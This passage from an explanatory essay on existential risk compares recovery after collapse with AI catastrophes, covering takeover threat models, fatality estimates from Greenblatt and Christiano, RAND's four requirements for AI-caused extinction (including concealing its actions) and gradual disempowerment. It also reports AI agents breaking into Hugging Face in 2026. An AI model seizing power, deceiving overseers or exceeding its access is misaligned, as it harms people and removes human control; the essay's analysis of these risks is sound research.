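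Rodriguez tried to estimate the time to recovery in a draft from 2019–20, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She drew heavily on Dartnell and on Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*. Her best guess is that even survivors who went back to hunting and gathering would regain industry in 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years. They would industrialize faster than our ancestors did because they would have books, scrap metal and machines to copy. The largest boost in her estimate, a factor of five to ten, comes from surviving institutions and values, and she calls that part very speculative.

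She then asked whether a natural disaster would kill everyone first. The table applies three upper limits on the natural extinction rate, which she took from a paper by Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall.

| Time to recover | Survival at 1 in 870,000 a year | Survival at 1 in 87,000 a year | Survival at 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 77% |
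| 33,000 years | 96% | 68% | 9% |

Rodriguez gives 32% where the table has 9%, but a constant risk of 1 in 14,000 a year does not produce 32%. The true annual risk is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000. However, these rates are based on humanity's whole history, and a few thousand frightened survivors might be easier to wipe out than the average prehistoric population.

The table also assumes that people who live long enough will rebuild. The philosopher William MacAskill is a little less confident of this, and in *What We Owe the Future* he puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95% if survivors have easily mined coal and 90% if they do not. Since writing her draft, Rodriguez has come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

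### The case against recovery

Industrial societies have already burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. *irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this fuel as usable only once and expresses doubt that charcoal could replace it. Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and survivors could reach that coal without advanced technology. This is a good answer for a collapse that happens soon, but it gets weaker with every decade of mining. Rodriguez is also much less sure that there would be enough resources to recover from many collapses.

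*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* develops that worry. Each attempt at civilisation uses up resources, so the next starts from a worse position. The essay defines recovery as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse, so a recovered civilisation would face the same dangers again. If survivors rebuild 90% of the time, and each rebuilt civilisation has a 50% chance of collapsing again before it reaches safety, humanity has an 82% chance of ever reaching safety, even if later attempts are no harder than the first.

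Survivors could also lose skills. When only a few people learn a craft, most of them end up worse at it than their teacher, and none may be talented enough to make up the loss. The people of one group of Pacific islands forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans largely lost the use of concrete for many centuries even though the Pantheon was still standing. The world now has 2.6 million libraries, far more than either of those societies had. Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 of these are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, so books there might last for centuries. Ord writes that after the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the essential records of civilisation and burying copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they expected the libraries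 of small university towns to survive. Books are less help with skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery.

A second disaster might strike before the survivors recovered. Rodriguez set most such cases aside, and some readers thought this made her too optimistic. For example, armies might become able to use their old nuclear weapons again before anyone had restored the treaties and chains of command that now restrain their use. A partial collapse could therefore be more dangerous than a total one, at least for a while.

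A pandemic would avoid several of these problems. It would not burn libraries or block sunlight, and each survivor would have more farmland, tools and fuel than before. Even if 99% of people died, the world would still have its railways and seed banks, and 83 million people to use them. At the fastest growth rate on record, 2.2% a year, the population would return to its present size in about two centuries. This assumes that the disease goes away. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, expects most collapses to be temporary but lists persistent pathogens among the things that could limit how much technology the survivors could support. If cities stayed infectious, survivors might be unable to use most of what they had inherited.

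### A permanently worse world

Recovery might also produce a world that most people would not want. Survivors could rebuild under a regime that used new technology to keep power forever, or the disaster could change their values for the worse. Rodriguez did not try to estimate these chances. One of her readers said her work had eased their fear of extinction but had hardly changed their fear of a bad recovery. Another thought engineered pandemics could bring mass surveillance and the end of liberal democracy without any collapse. The formula at the start of this section leaves out that route.

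Invented figures show how much these later steps can matter. Suppose a pandemic that kills half of humanity has a 0.1% chance of going on to kill everyone directly and a 10% chance of causing a worldwide collapse. An analyst is 80% confident that survivors would fail to recover only 1% of the time. The analyst also sees a 20% chance that the pessimists are right about coal and lost skills, in which case the failure rate would be 26%. The average is

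0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 26% = 6%

If 2% of recoveries lead to a permanently worse world, the existential risk from such a pandemic is as follows.

| Route | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extinction | – | 0.1% |
| Collapse without recovery | 10% × 6% | 0.6% |
| Recovery into a permanently worse world | 10% × 94% × 2% | 0.19% |

Failure to recover contributes six times as much risk as direct extinction, even though the analyst thinks recovery is 94% likely. Most of that risk comes from the view the analyst thinks is probably wrong. If the analyst became certain that the failure rate was 1%, failure to recover would contribute only 0.1%, the same as direct extinction. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* notes that people who disagree about these odds also disagree about whether preventing collapse should be a top priority.

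## Would an AI catastrophe be harder to survive or reverse?

People can hide from a pandemic because a pathogen does not look for them. Armstrong thinks a hostile AI system would, so he expects the last 5% of people to die soon after the first 95%. His claim holds only if the AI system pursues goals, can defeat the people who resist it, keeps running after the society that built it has broken down, and has a reason to kill the survivors or at least keep them powerless. If any of these conditions is not met, the survivors of an AI disaster are in much the same position as the survivors of a war or a plague.

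### Goals, strength and electricity

Here, a system pursues a goal if it finds another way when something blocks the first one, even if it has no feelings or malice. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot notice that people have fled to an island and work out how to reach them. AI agents already get around obstacles on a small scale, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody knows whether a future system would pursue one goal for years while it reorganised the world.

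Defeating human resistance is a much stronger requirement. Unlike a virus, an AI system that can plan could anticipate a border closure and act before it. But the system would also need a way to act in the physical world, and it might still lose if it were only slightly more capable than its opponents.

AI systems are less able than pathogens to survive without an industrial society, because they run on electricity and computer chips, which human workers currently supply. RAND, an American research organisation, examined a scenario in which an AI system used machines to spread a pathogen. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI system that killed most of humanity today would therefore probably destroy itself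 too. Unless it had robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, it would need people to run them, so it would have a reason to control people but not to kill them all.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking) might go after survivors. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all forever. A reader replied that a society of superintelligent machines could run several AI guards for every human, and that this would take few resources compared with feeding the people.

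Armstrong's premises are also in tension. Survivors are most dangerous to a weak AI system, but a weak system may be unable to reach them all or to manage without them. A very powerful system could reach everybody, but the survivors would hardly threaten it, so it would need some other reason to kill them. The argument that an AI system would need to remove rivals is therefore most convincing for systems of intermediate power.

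### Why everyone might die

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, think there is such a reason. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In their view, this would happen if the AI system used the Earth's matter and energy to pursue a goal of its own, even if it did not hate people.

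Soares's essay explains how an AI system indifferent to people could kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy to expand faster. It could also get far more energy by surrounding the sun with collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Some people object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them. He thinks people would likewise survive only if the AI system valued having them around. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two main reasons not to expect this: people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

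The book's title sounds more certain than its authors are. Another page on the website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might survive, just as humanity might survive AI, but the page calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that a superintelligence would bring a significant chance of human extinction, but he doubts that extinction would be almost certain. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests that developers might design the system to be humble and cautious, and that superintelligent machines might be worthy descendants of humanity. Such descendants would not prevent extinction, but, like the flourishing successors that Greaves describes, they might keep it from being an existential catastrophe.

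Yudkowsky and Soares predict what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so their prediction combines the chance that it takes control with the chance that everyone then dies. Someone could think that a takeover is almost certain but that the chance of everyone dying afterwards is 50% or less.

### Takeover without extinction

Humanity could lose its future in an AI takeover that killed no one. Armstrong described such a takeover in his interview with The Next Web. If programmers managed to give a superintelligence a rule against killing humans, he said, it might put everyone in concrete bunkers 10 kilometres underground and keep them alive on feeding drips, because anything else would leave them at greater risk.

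Such a takeover would be hard to reverse. The survivors of a pandemic can rebuild because nothing is trying to stop them, while an AI system in control could stop any attempt that threatened its goals. Human dictators age, quarrel with their generals and die, and their regimes often fall afterwards. An AI system could copy itself and would not have to age. People might still regain control if the system broke down, fought with other AI systems or chose to give power back, but they could not count on any of these.

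In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill on average about half of the people alive at the time, with about a 25% chance of extinction. By takeover he means that misaligned AI systems, whose behaviour goes badly against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. He also counts people as dead if an AI system changes them without their consent until they are effectively someone else. He counts the outcome as extinction only if everyone is dead, including in this sense, within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative.

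The largest danger in his estimate is industrial growth. If AI systems with total power had no motive to spare people, this growth would probably kill everyone as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The AI systems would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive to spare people might be enough.

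Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would have such a motive. They might acquire it in training, or expect to meet aliens who would reward them for sparing people. Even if they did have it, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail to save anyone. The systems might be in too much of a hurry to accept even a short delay, be in a race with rivals that none of them could risk losing, or never get round to such a minor task. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a weak motive exists and is enough.

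He adds two smaller dangers, as the table shows.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| A motive to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, or keeping power afterwards | Not given | 5% |
| All causes | Not given | about 25% |

In the three-quarters of takeovers that leave survivors, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average toll to about half.

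These figures also provide a rough test of Armstrong's claim. Greenblatt estimates that industrial growth kills a large share of people in 25% of takeovers, including 15% in which it kills everyone, so about 60% of these disasters end in extinction. A commenter on Soares's essay at first gave a two-thirds chance that an AI takeover that had killed more than 99% of people would kill the rest, but later thought mass death and extinction less likely. By contrast, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a tenth of biological attacks that killed at least 5 billion people would end in extinction. All these numbers are guesses, and "a large share" is vague, but they fit Armstrong's expectation that an AI disaster is more likely than a biological one to end in extinction. They do not support his near-certainty that the survivors of an AI disaster would die soon afterwards.

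### Would an AI system spare people?

Greenblatt's estimate depends most on the 85% chance that AI systems would care even a little about people. One of his readers put that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could make a system care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover as well. With the reader's figure, a weak motive would save people in only about a tenth of takeovers instead of 70%.

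Another reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, and that an AI system with a slight preference for a world with humans might sacrifice humanity to gain a hundred billion stars. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources, however large the absolute amount. He thinks many people have this attitude, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. No one knows whether AI systems that learned from human writing would acquire it too.

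Paul Christiano, who in 2023 ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had made a similar case in reply to Soares. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other causes. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, not 99%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could decide the winner and none could protect people without risking defeat.

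Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI's weak concern for humans would probably become distorted. Even people who love nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter people first, or grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, arguing that a superintelligence secure in its power could let humanity survive and even flourish on a small share of resources. This assumes that the system values people roughly as much as humans would value a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People lose control of the future in both accounts. If that counts as an existential catastrophe, the disagreement matters much more for the number of deaths than for the existential risk.

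Greenblatt's readers also argued about whether a takeover would require mass killing. One pointed out that the leaders of a human coup usually want living subjects, but an AI system with robots might not. Greenblatt replied that a bloodless coup is often the best strategy because killing provokes resistance, and that a patient system could build up power without killing. He thinks weaker systems would be more likely to kill because they would be less certain to win any other way.

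### Christiano's separate probabilities

In April 2023, soon after his reply to Soares, Christiano published separate estimates of the chances of takeover, mass death and a ruined future.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons within ten years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

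By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover, because nothing outside the world would correct its course.

These figures imply that half of all takeovers would kill most people, which agrees with Greenblatt's estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, because Christiano said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. A commenter with similar estimates thought the resemblance mainly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

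### Could an AI system kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether an AI system could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would have a motive. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the three researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

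The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The researchers could not rule out extinction by pandemic, but an AI system would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. They judged that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, though The Sociable reports that the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

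They concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to continue without human support

Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that somebody might plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident.

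RAND and Soares disagree on the first item. RAND holds that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody, human or machine, was trying to cause it. That is convincing for the methods RAND studied, which would all need long and careful preparation. But Soares describes a system that already controls the world and destroys people's habitat in the course of other work. Such a system could cause extinction without having it as an objective, and RAND's scenarios do not include it.

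The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that those who seize power rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. The comparison leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting, but it shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination. Conquest can also be temporary, as the occupation ended after five years. However, the Netherlands had powerful allies outside German control, and after a worldwide takeover there might be no one in a position to help.

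### When the weapon is a pathogen

An AI system that used a pathogen would combine the dangers of both domains. The disease would spread by itself, and the system could plan how to reach people the disease missed. Unlike a human attacker, an AI system cannot fall ill, although it would still need electricity and working machines. The same pathogen might therefore be more likely to cause extinction if an AI system used it than if a terrorist did.

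Coefficient Giving's essay counts such cases as part of the existential risk from biology, so a comparison that counted them under AI instead would have to lower the biological estimate by the same amount.

Some of the defences are the same too. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of RAND exercises about a scenario called "Viral Uplift". Its proposals for the American government include better monitoring of how advanced AI spreads and better early warning of outbreaks. Early warning helps whether the attacker is a person or a machine, but it might come too late against an AI system that already controlled the factories and networks.

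### Losing control slowly

Some routes to a permanent loss of control involve no disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system seized power, through steps that might each seem sensible to those taking them. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work and taxes, and companies depend on people as workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. Organisations that kept humans in charge might fall behind competitors that did not, and the people or systems that grew rich from AI could use the money to change the law in their favour.

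The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, in which one overwhelming event ends humanity's prospects, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* has a similar category, "decay", for structural failures that make extinction much more likely without a destructive war or dramatic takeover.

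The 2024 *Science* article *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* lists large-scale social harms separately from an irreversible loss of control over AI systems. If Kasirzadeh is right, the social harms could become irreversible too.

Slow decline should be easier to reverse than a sudden takeover, at least at first. People would have years in which to vote, strike, pass laws or stop using the systems that were replacing them. But they would be losing these same powers, and might not notice when it became too late. History offers little guidance, because earlier technologies put many people out of work without making human labour unnecessary. A small group of people might also keep control of the machines, which could lead to a permanent human dictatorship rather than an AI takeover.

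### Is AI more than ten times as dangerous?

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the existential risk from AI is more than ten times as large as the risk from biotechnology. He divides each risk into accidents and deliberate acts, and relies on three premises:

1. A biological accident is much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than deliberate misuse of biology.
2. A deliberate existential catastrophe from AI is at least as likely as one from biology.
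3. Accidents account for more than 90% of the existential risk from AI.

Few people want to kill everyone, so a technology that can do so only if someone intends it is less dangerous than one that can do so by accident. An accident with a pathogen usually releases something nobody designed to end humanity, and the pathogen does not adapt to people's plans, whereas an accident with AI could create a capable opponent.

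If a is the share of AI risk that comes from accidents, b is the same share for biology, and r is the deliberate AI risk divided by the deliberate biological risk, then

AI risk / biological risk = r × (1 − b) / (1 − a)

Carey's limiting values (a = 90%, b close to zero and r = 1) give a ratio of 10. The table shows how the ratio changes with other, purely illustrative values.

| Accidents as a share of AI risk | Accidents as a share of biological risk | Deliberate AI risk / deliberate biological risk | AI risk / biological risk |
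|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The premise about biological accidents is plausible for ordinary laboratories. But Coefficient Giving's essay attributes most of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised releases. It is unclear how Carey's scheme would classify a catastrophic weapon that a government builds deliberately but that escapes by accident. Mirror bacteria are another possible exception. If accidents made up half of the biological risk, AI would be five times as dangerous as synthetic biology instead of ten times.

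Carey offers little defense of the premise about deliberate catastrophes because he thinks discussing it publicly could help attackers. He says only that AI seems to be the more powerful technology. His caution is understandable, but it gives readers little to check. The answer also depends on whether an attack using a pathogen designed with an AI model counts under AI, biology or both.

Carey's premise that accidents cause more than 90% of AI risk is doubtful even on the estimates of people who worry about takeover. Christiano gives a 22% chance of takeover and a 9% chance of mass death from other causes, such as war or terrorism. Even if every takeover counts as an accident, takeover makes up only 71% of the total. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of the book, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and treats the deliberate use of AI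 to cause extinction as a separate risk. For Carey's premise to hold with that estimate, the deliberate risk would have to be below about 0.3%.

It is also hard to strengthen one of these premises without weakening another. For example, the possibility that a dictator could use AI to rule forever is a reason to think a deliberate AI catastrophe is more likely than a biological one, but it also reduces the share of AI risk that comes from accidents.

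One reader raised the question of timing. Suppose dangerous AI and dangerous biotechnology are equally likely to arrive first, and the chance that the first arrival causes an existential catastrophe is 95% if it is AI and 50% if it is biotechnology. These figures are invented. If we ignore whichever arrives second, the overall risk is 47.5% from AI and 25% from biotechnology, a ratio of less than two. A tenfold difference is impossible when the smaller risk is above 10%, because the larger one cannot exceed 100%.

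If AI takeover is a serious possibility, Carey's argument gives a good reason to expect more existential risk from AI than from biology, but it does not establish that the risk is ten times as great. Carey notes that Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put it at about three times as great, and the argument fits that ratio at least as well.

### Which AI disasters are hard to survive?

Armstrong's premises describe a takeover, but most of the ways AI could kill a million people don't require one. If AI advice led two governments into a nuclear war, there need not be an AI system hunting the survivors afterwards. If criminals used AI to shut down a country's power supply, engineers could repair it, and people elsewhere could send help. The survivors' chances would depend on food, shelter and cooperation, as they would after any other disaster of that size.

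Takeover may not be the only important case, even at the highest death tolls. Christiano estimates a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, and 9 of those 20 percentage points come from causes other than takeover. These other causes presumably account for a larger share of smaller disasters, since it is easier to kill a million people than to take over the world.

Suppose that 2% of AI disasters that kill at least a million people are part of a takeover. If 95% of those takeovers become existential catastrophes, but only 0.1% of the other disasters do, the average is

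0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 2%

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a high conditional probability for takeover does not apply to serious AI harm in general. Applying the 95% to every AI disaster of that size would overstate the danger by a factor of almost fifty.

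## What do surveys and forecasts say, and how far can they be trusted?

Real estimates of these probabilities come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 2% for engineered pandemics from an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, which also covered AI and smaller disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimates for the period up to 2100. The last two columns below show the chance of extinction divided by the chance of each smaller disaster, which gives a rough estimate of the probability of extinction if that disaster happens.

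| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction, given 1 million dead | Extinction, given 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

These medians closely match the common view. They imply that an engineered pandemic is three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but that AI is two and a half times as likely to kill everyone.

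The wording contributed to this pattern, because participants gave figures for every kind of engineered pandemic but only for "superintelligent AI", which leaves out more ordinary AI disasters. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians may be lower.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and its organisers paid more attention to definitions. They asked for the chance that each technology would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and the chance that it would cause extinction by then. The biological figures below come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the AI figures come from Rose Hadshar's write-up with the organisers.

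| Forecasters | Cause | 10% of humanity dead | Extinction | Extinction, given 10% dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Biology experts | Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters agreed with half of the common view. By their figures, an AI catastrophe is about fourteen times as likely to end in extinction as an engineered pandemic of the same size. By the experts' figures, the pandemic is slightly more likely to end in extinction.

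Neither group's forecasts support the other half of the common view. The superforecasters thought AI nearly three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a global catastrophe, and the experts thought it four times as likely. In 2008 the order was reversed for a catastrophe that killed a billion people. That is only a little above the tournament's threshold, so the change of threshold explains little. The tournament also differed in that its AI questions covered all AI, and a different group of people answered them fourteen years later. Every type of expert in the tournament, including those who worked on neither technology, ranked biology below AI and nuclear weapons at both levels, so the experts on each technology probably weren't just using different standards.

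Biology might still be more likely than AI to cause a disaster with a lower death toll. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (83 million people today) within five years, and the biology experts gave 10.25%. The organisers did not ask a matching question about AI, but the chance that AI kills 1% must be at least as high as the chance that it kills 10%. This puts the experts' figure for AI at 12% or more, above the 10.25% for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' figure for AI would be at least 2.13%, which could be below their 4% for pathogens.

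The AI forecasts also had earlier deadlines, and the implied conditional probability rises with time.

| Deadline | Superforecasters: 10% dead | Superforecasters: extinction | Ratio | AI experts: 10% dead | AI experts: extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |

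The superforecasters' figures imply that an AI catastrophe before 2030 would be no more likely to end in extinction than an engineered pandemic. This makes sense if an AI system needs its own robots and factories before it can do without people. Any single estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction therefore depends on the forecast's deadline as well as the death toll used to define a catastrophe.

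### How solid is the experts' 33%?

Fourteen of the tournament's experts specialised in biological risk. Eight were graduate students, and only one had expertise in synthetic biology. Seven answered the final survey, which produced the medians of 3% and 1%. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so each figure may be one person's guess, and the two may come from different people.

Dividing one median by another can mislead even in a large group. Suppose three forecasters answer as follows.

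| | 10% of humanity dead | Extinction | Extinction, given 10% dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Second forecaster | 3% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Third forecaster | 40% | 2% | 5% |
| Median | 3% | 1% | 5% |

The medians in the first two columns are the same as the biology experts' medians, and dividing them gives 33%. Yet the median forecaster in this group thinks only 5% of catastrophes would end in extinction. Finding out what the experts believed would require dividing each expert's two answers before taking the median. The same problem affects every ratio in the tables above, including the 100% for AI in 2008.

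The superforecasters' 1% is no more reliable. They answered the questions about engineered pathogens before and after the tournament. Between the two surveys, their median probability of extinction fell roughly tenfold, while their median probability of a global catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. The implied probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction must therefore have been several times higher a few months earlier. The experts' median probability of extinction rose slightly over the same period.

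Nobody can check the reasons for either change, because the organisers asked for only numbers on these questions. For most questions, the forecasters wrote down their arguments and debated them in teams. The organisers kept these ones out of the main tournament because they feared that a written debate about how to kill everyone with a pathogen might inspire an attack.

The experts' answers to narrower questions are also hard to reconcile with their overall pessimism. Their median forecast for biological weapons attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero for both states and non-state groups, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2 such attacks in total. The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, slightly fewer than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their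 estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose.

If so, the same event could appear under both headings, because the tournament's AI forecasters listed biological weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This could change the ratios a lot. The experts gave a 3% chance to a global catastrophe from engineered pathogens and a 1% chance to extinction. If AI systems were responsible for 1 percentage point of the first figure and 0.9 points of the second, the remaining risk from biology would be a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of extinction, and the chance of extinction given a catastrophe would fall from 33% to 5%. This split is invented, but it is in line with the Coefficient Giving essay, which attributed much of the existential risk from biology to indirect routes, including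 AI.

### Other estimates of the worst outcome

Most published estimates cover only the worst outcome, and their definitions of it differ. The table compares several that Williams and Hadshar collected. Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts. Some of the biological figures include natural pathogens, which add very little to the totals.

| Source | Biology | AI | AI ÷ biology | Outcome |
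|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% | 10% | 3 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2.05% | 5% | 2.4 | Extinction by 2100 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 1.01% | 3% | 3 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 |
| Metaculus | 0.17% | 1.9% | 11 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% | 0.38% | 32 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 |
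| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% | – | – | "Infinite impact" by 2115 |

("Infinite impact" is Pamlin and Armstrong's term for the end of human life or a collapse without recovery.)

The biological estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, partly because their definitions differ. Ord counts permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction and allows twenty more years, so his figure should be higher. But the lowest figure in the column also covers permanent collapse, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

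AI ranks first in every row that has both figures, by a factor that varies from 2.4 to 32. This agreement counts for less because Ord, Sandberg, Bostrom and Armstrong were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute and had discussed these risks with one another for years. The superforecasters are the best independent check, and they gave AI the largest lead.

Few of these sources include a smaller disaster that would allow a conditional probability. Metaculus forecasters gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the population by more than 10% by 2100, so by their figures nearly half of such catastrophes would end in near-extinction or worse. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a similar ratio by a different method. He estimated four probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

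1. People can afford to build advanced AI systems capable of planning (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would (40%).
4. Some systems do seek power, and cause perhaps a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 14% chance that AI causes a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies that a disaster of that size would lead to existential catastrophe a little over a third of the time. His estimate is useful because a critic who rejects one step can recalculate the result. It covers only disasters in which AI seeks power and, like the 2008 survey, omits more ordinary ones.

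### What do AI researchers think?

Larger surveys have asked AI researchers about their own field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave about a one in three chance that machines with human-level intelligence and their successors would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016. In the first, the median researcher gave a 10% chance to a bad outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. In the 2022 survey, researchers again divided their probability between five outcomes, and the median for the worst was 5%, according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023).

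By the 2016 medians, a third of all outcomes that are at least bad would be extremely bad. This is not the probability that a disaster of a given size would lead to extinction, because "bad" has no death toll attached, and one researcher might have pictured mass unemployment while another pictured a war.

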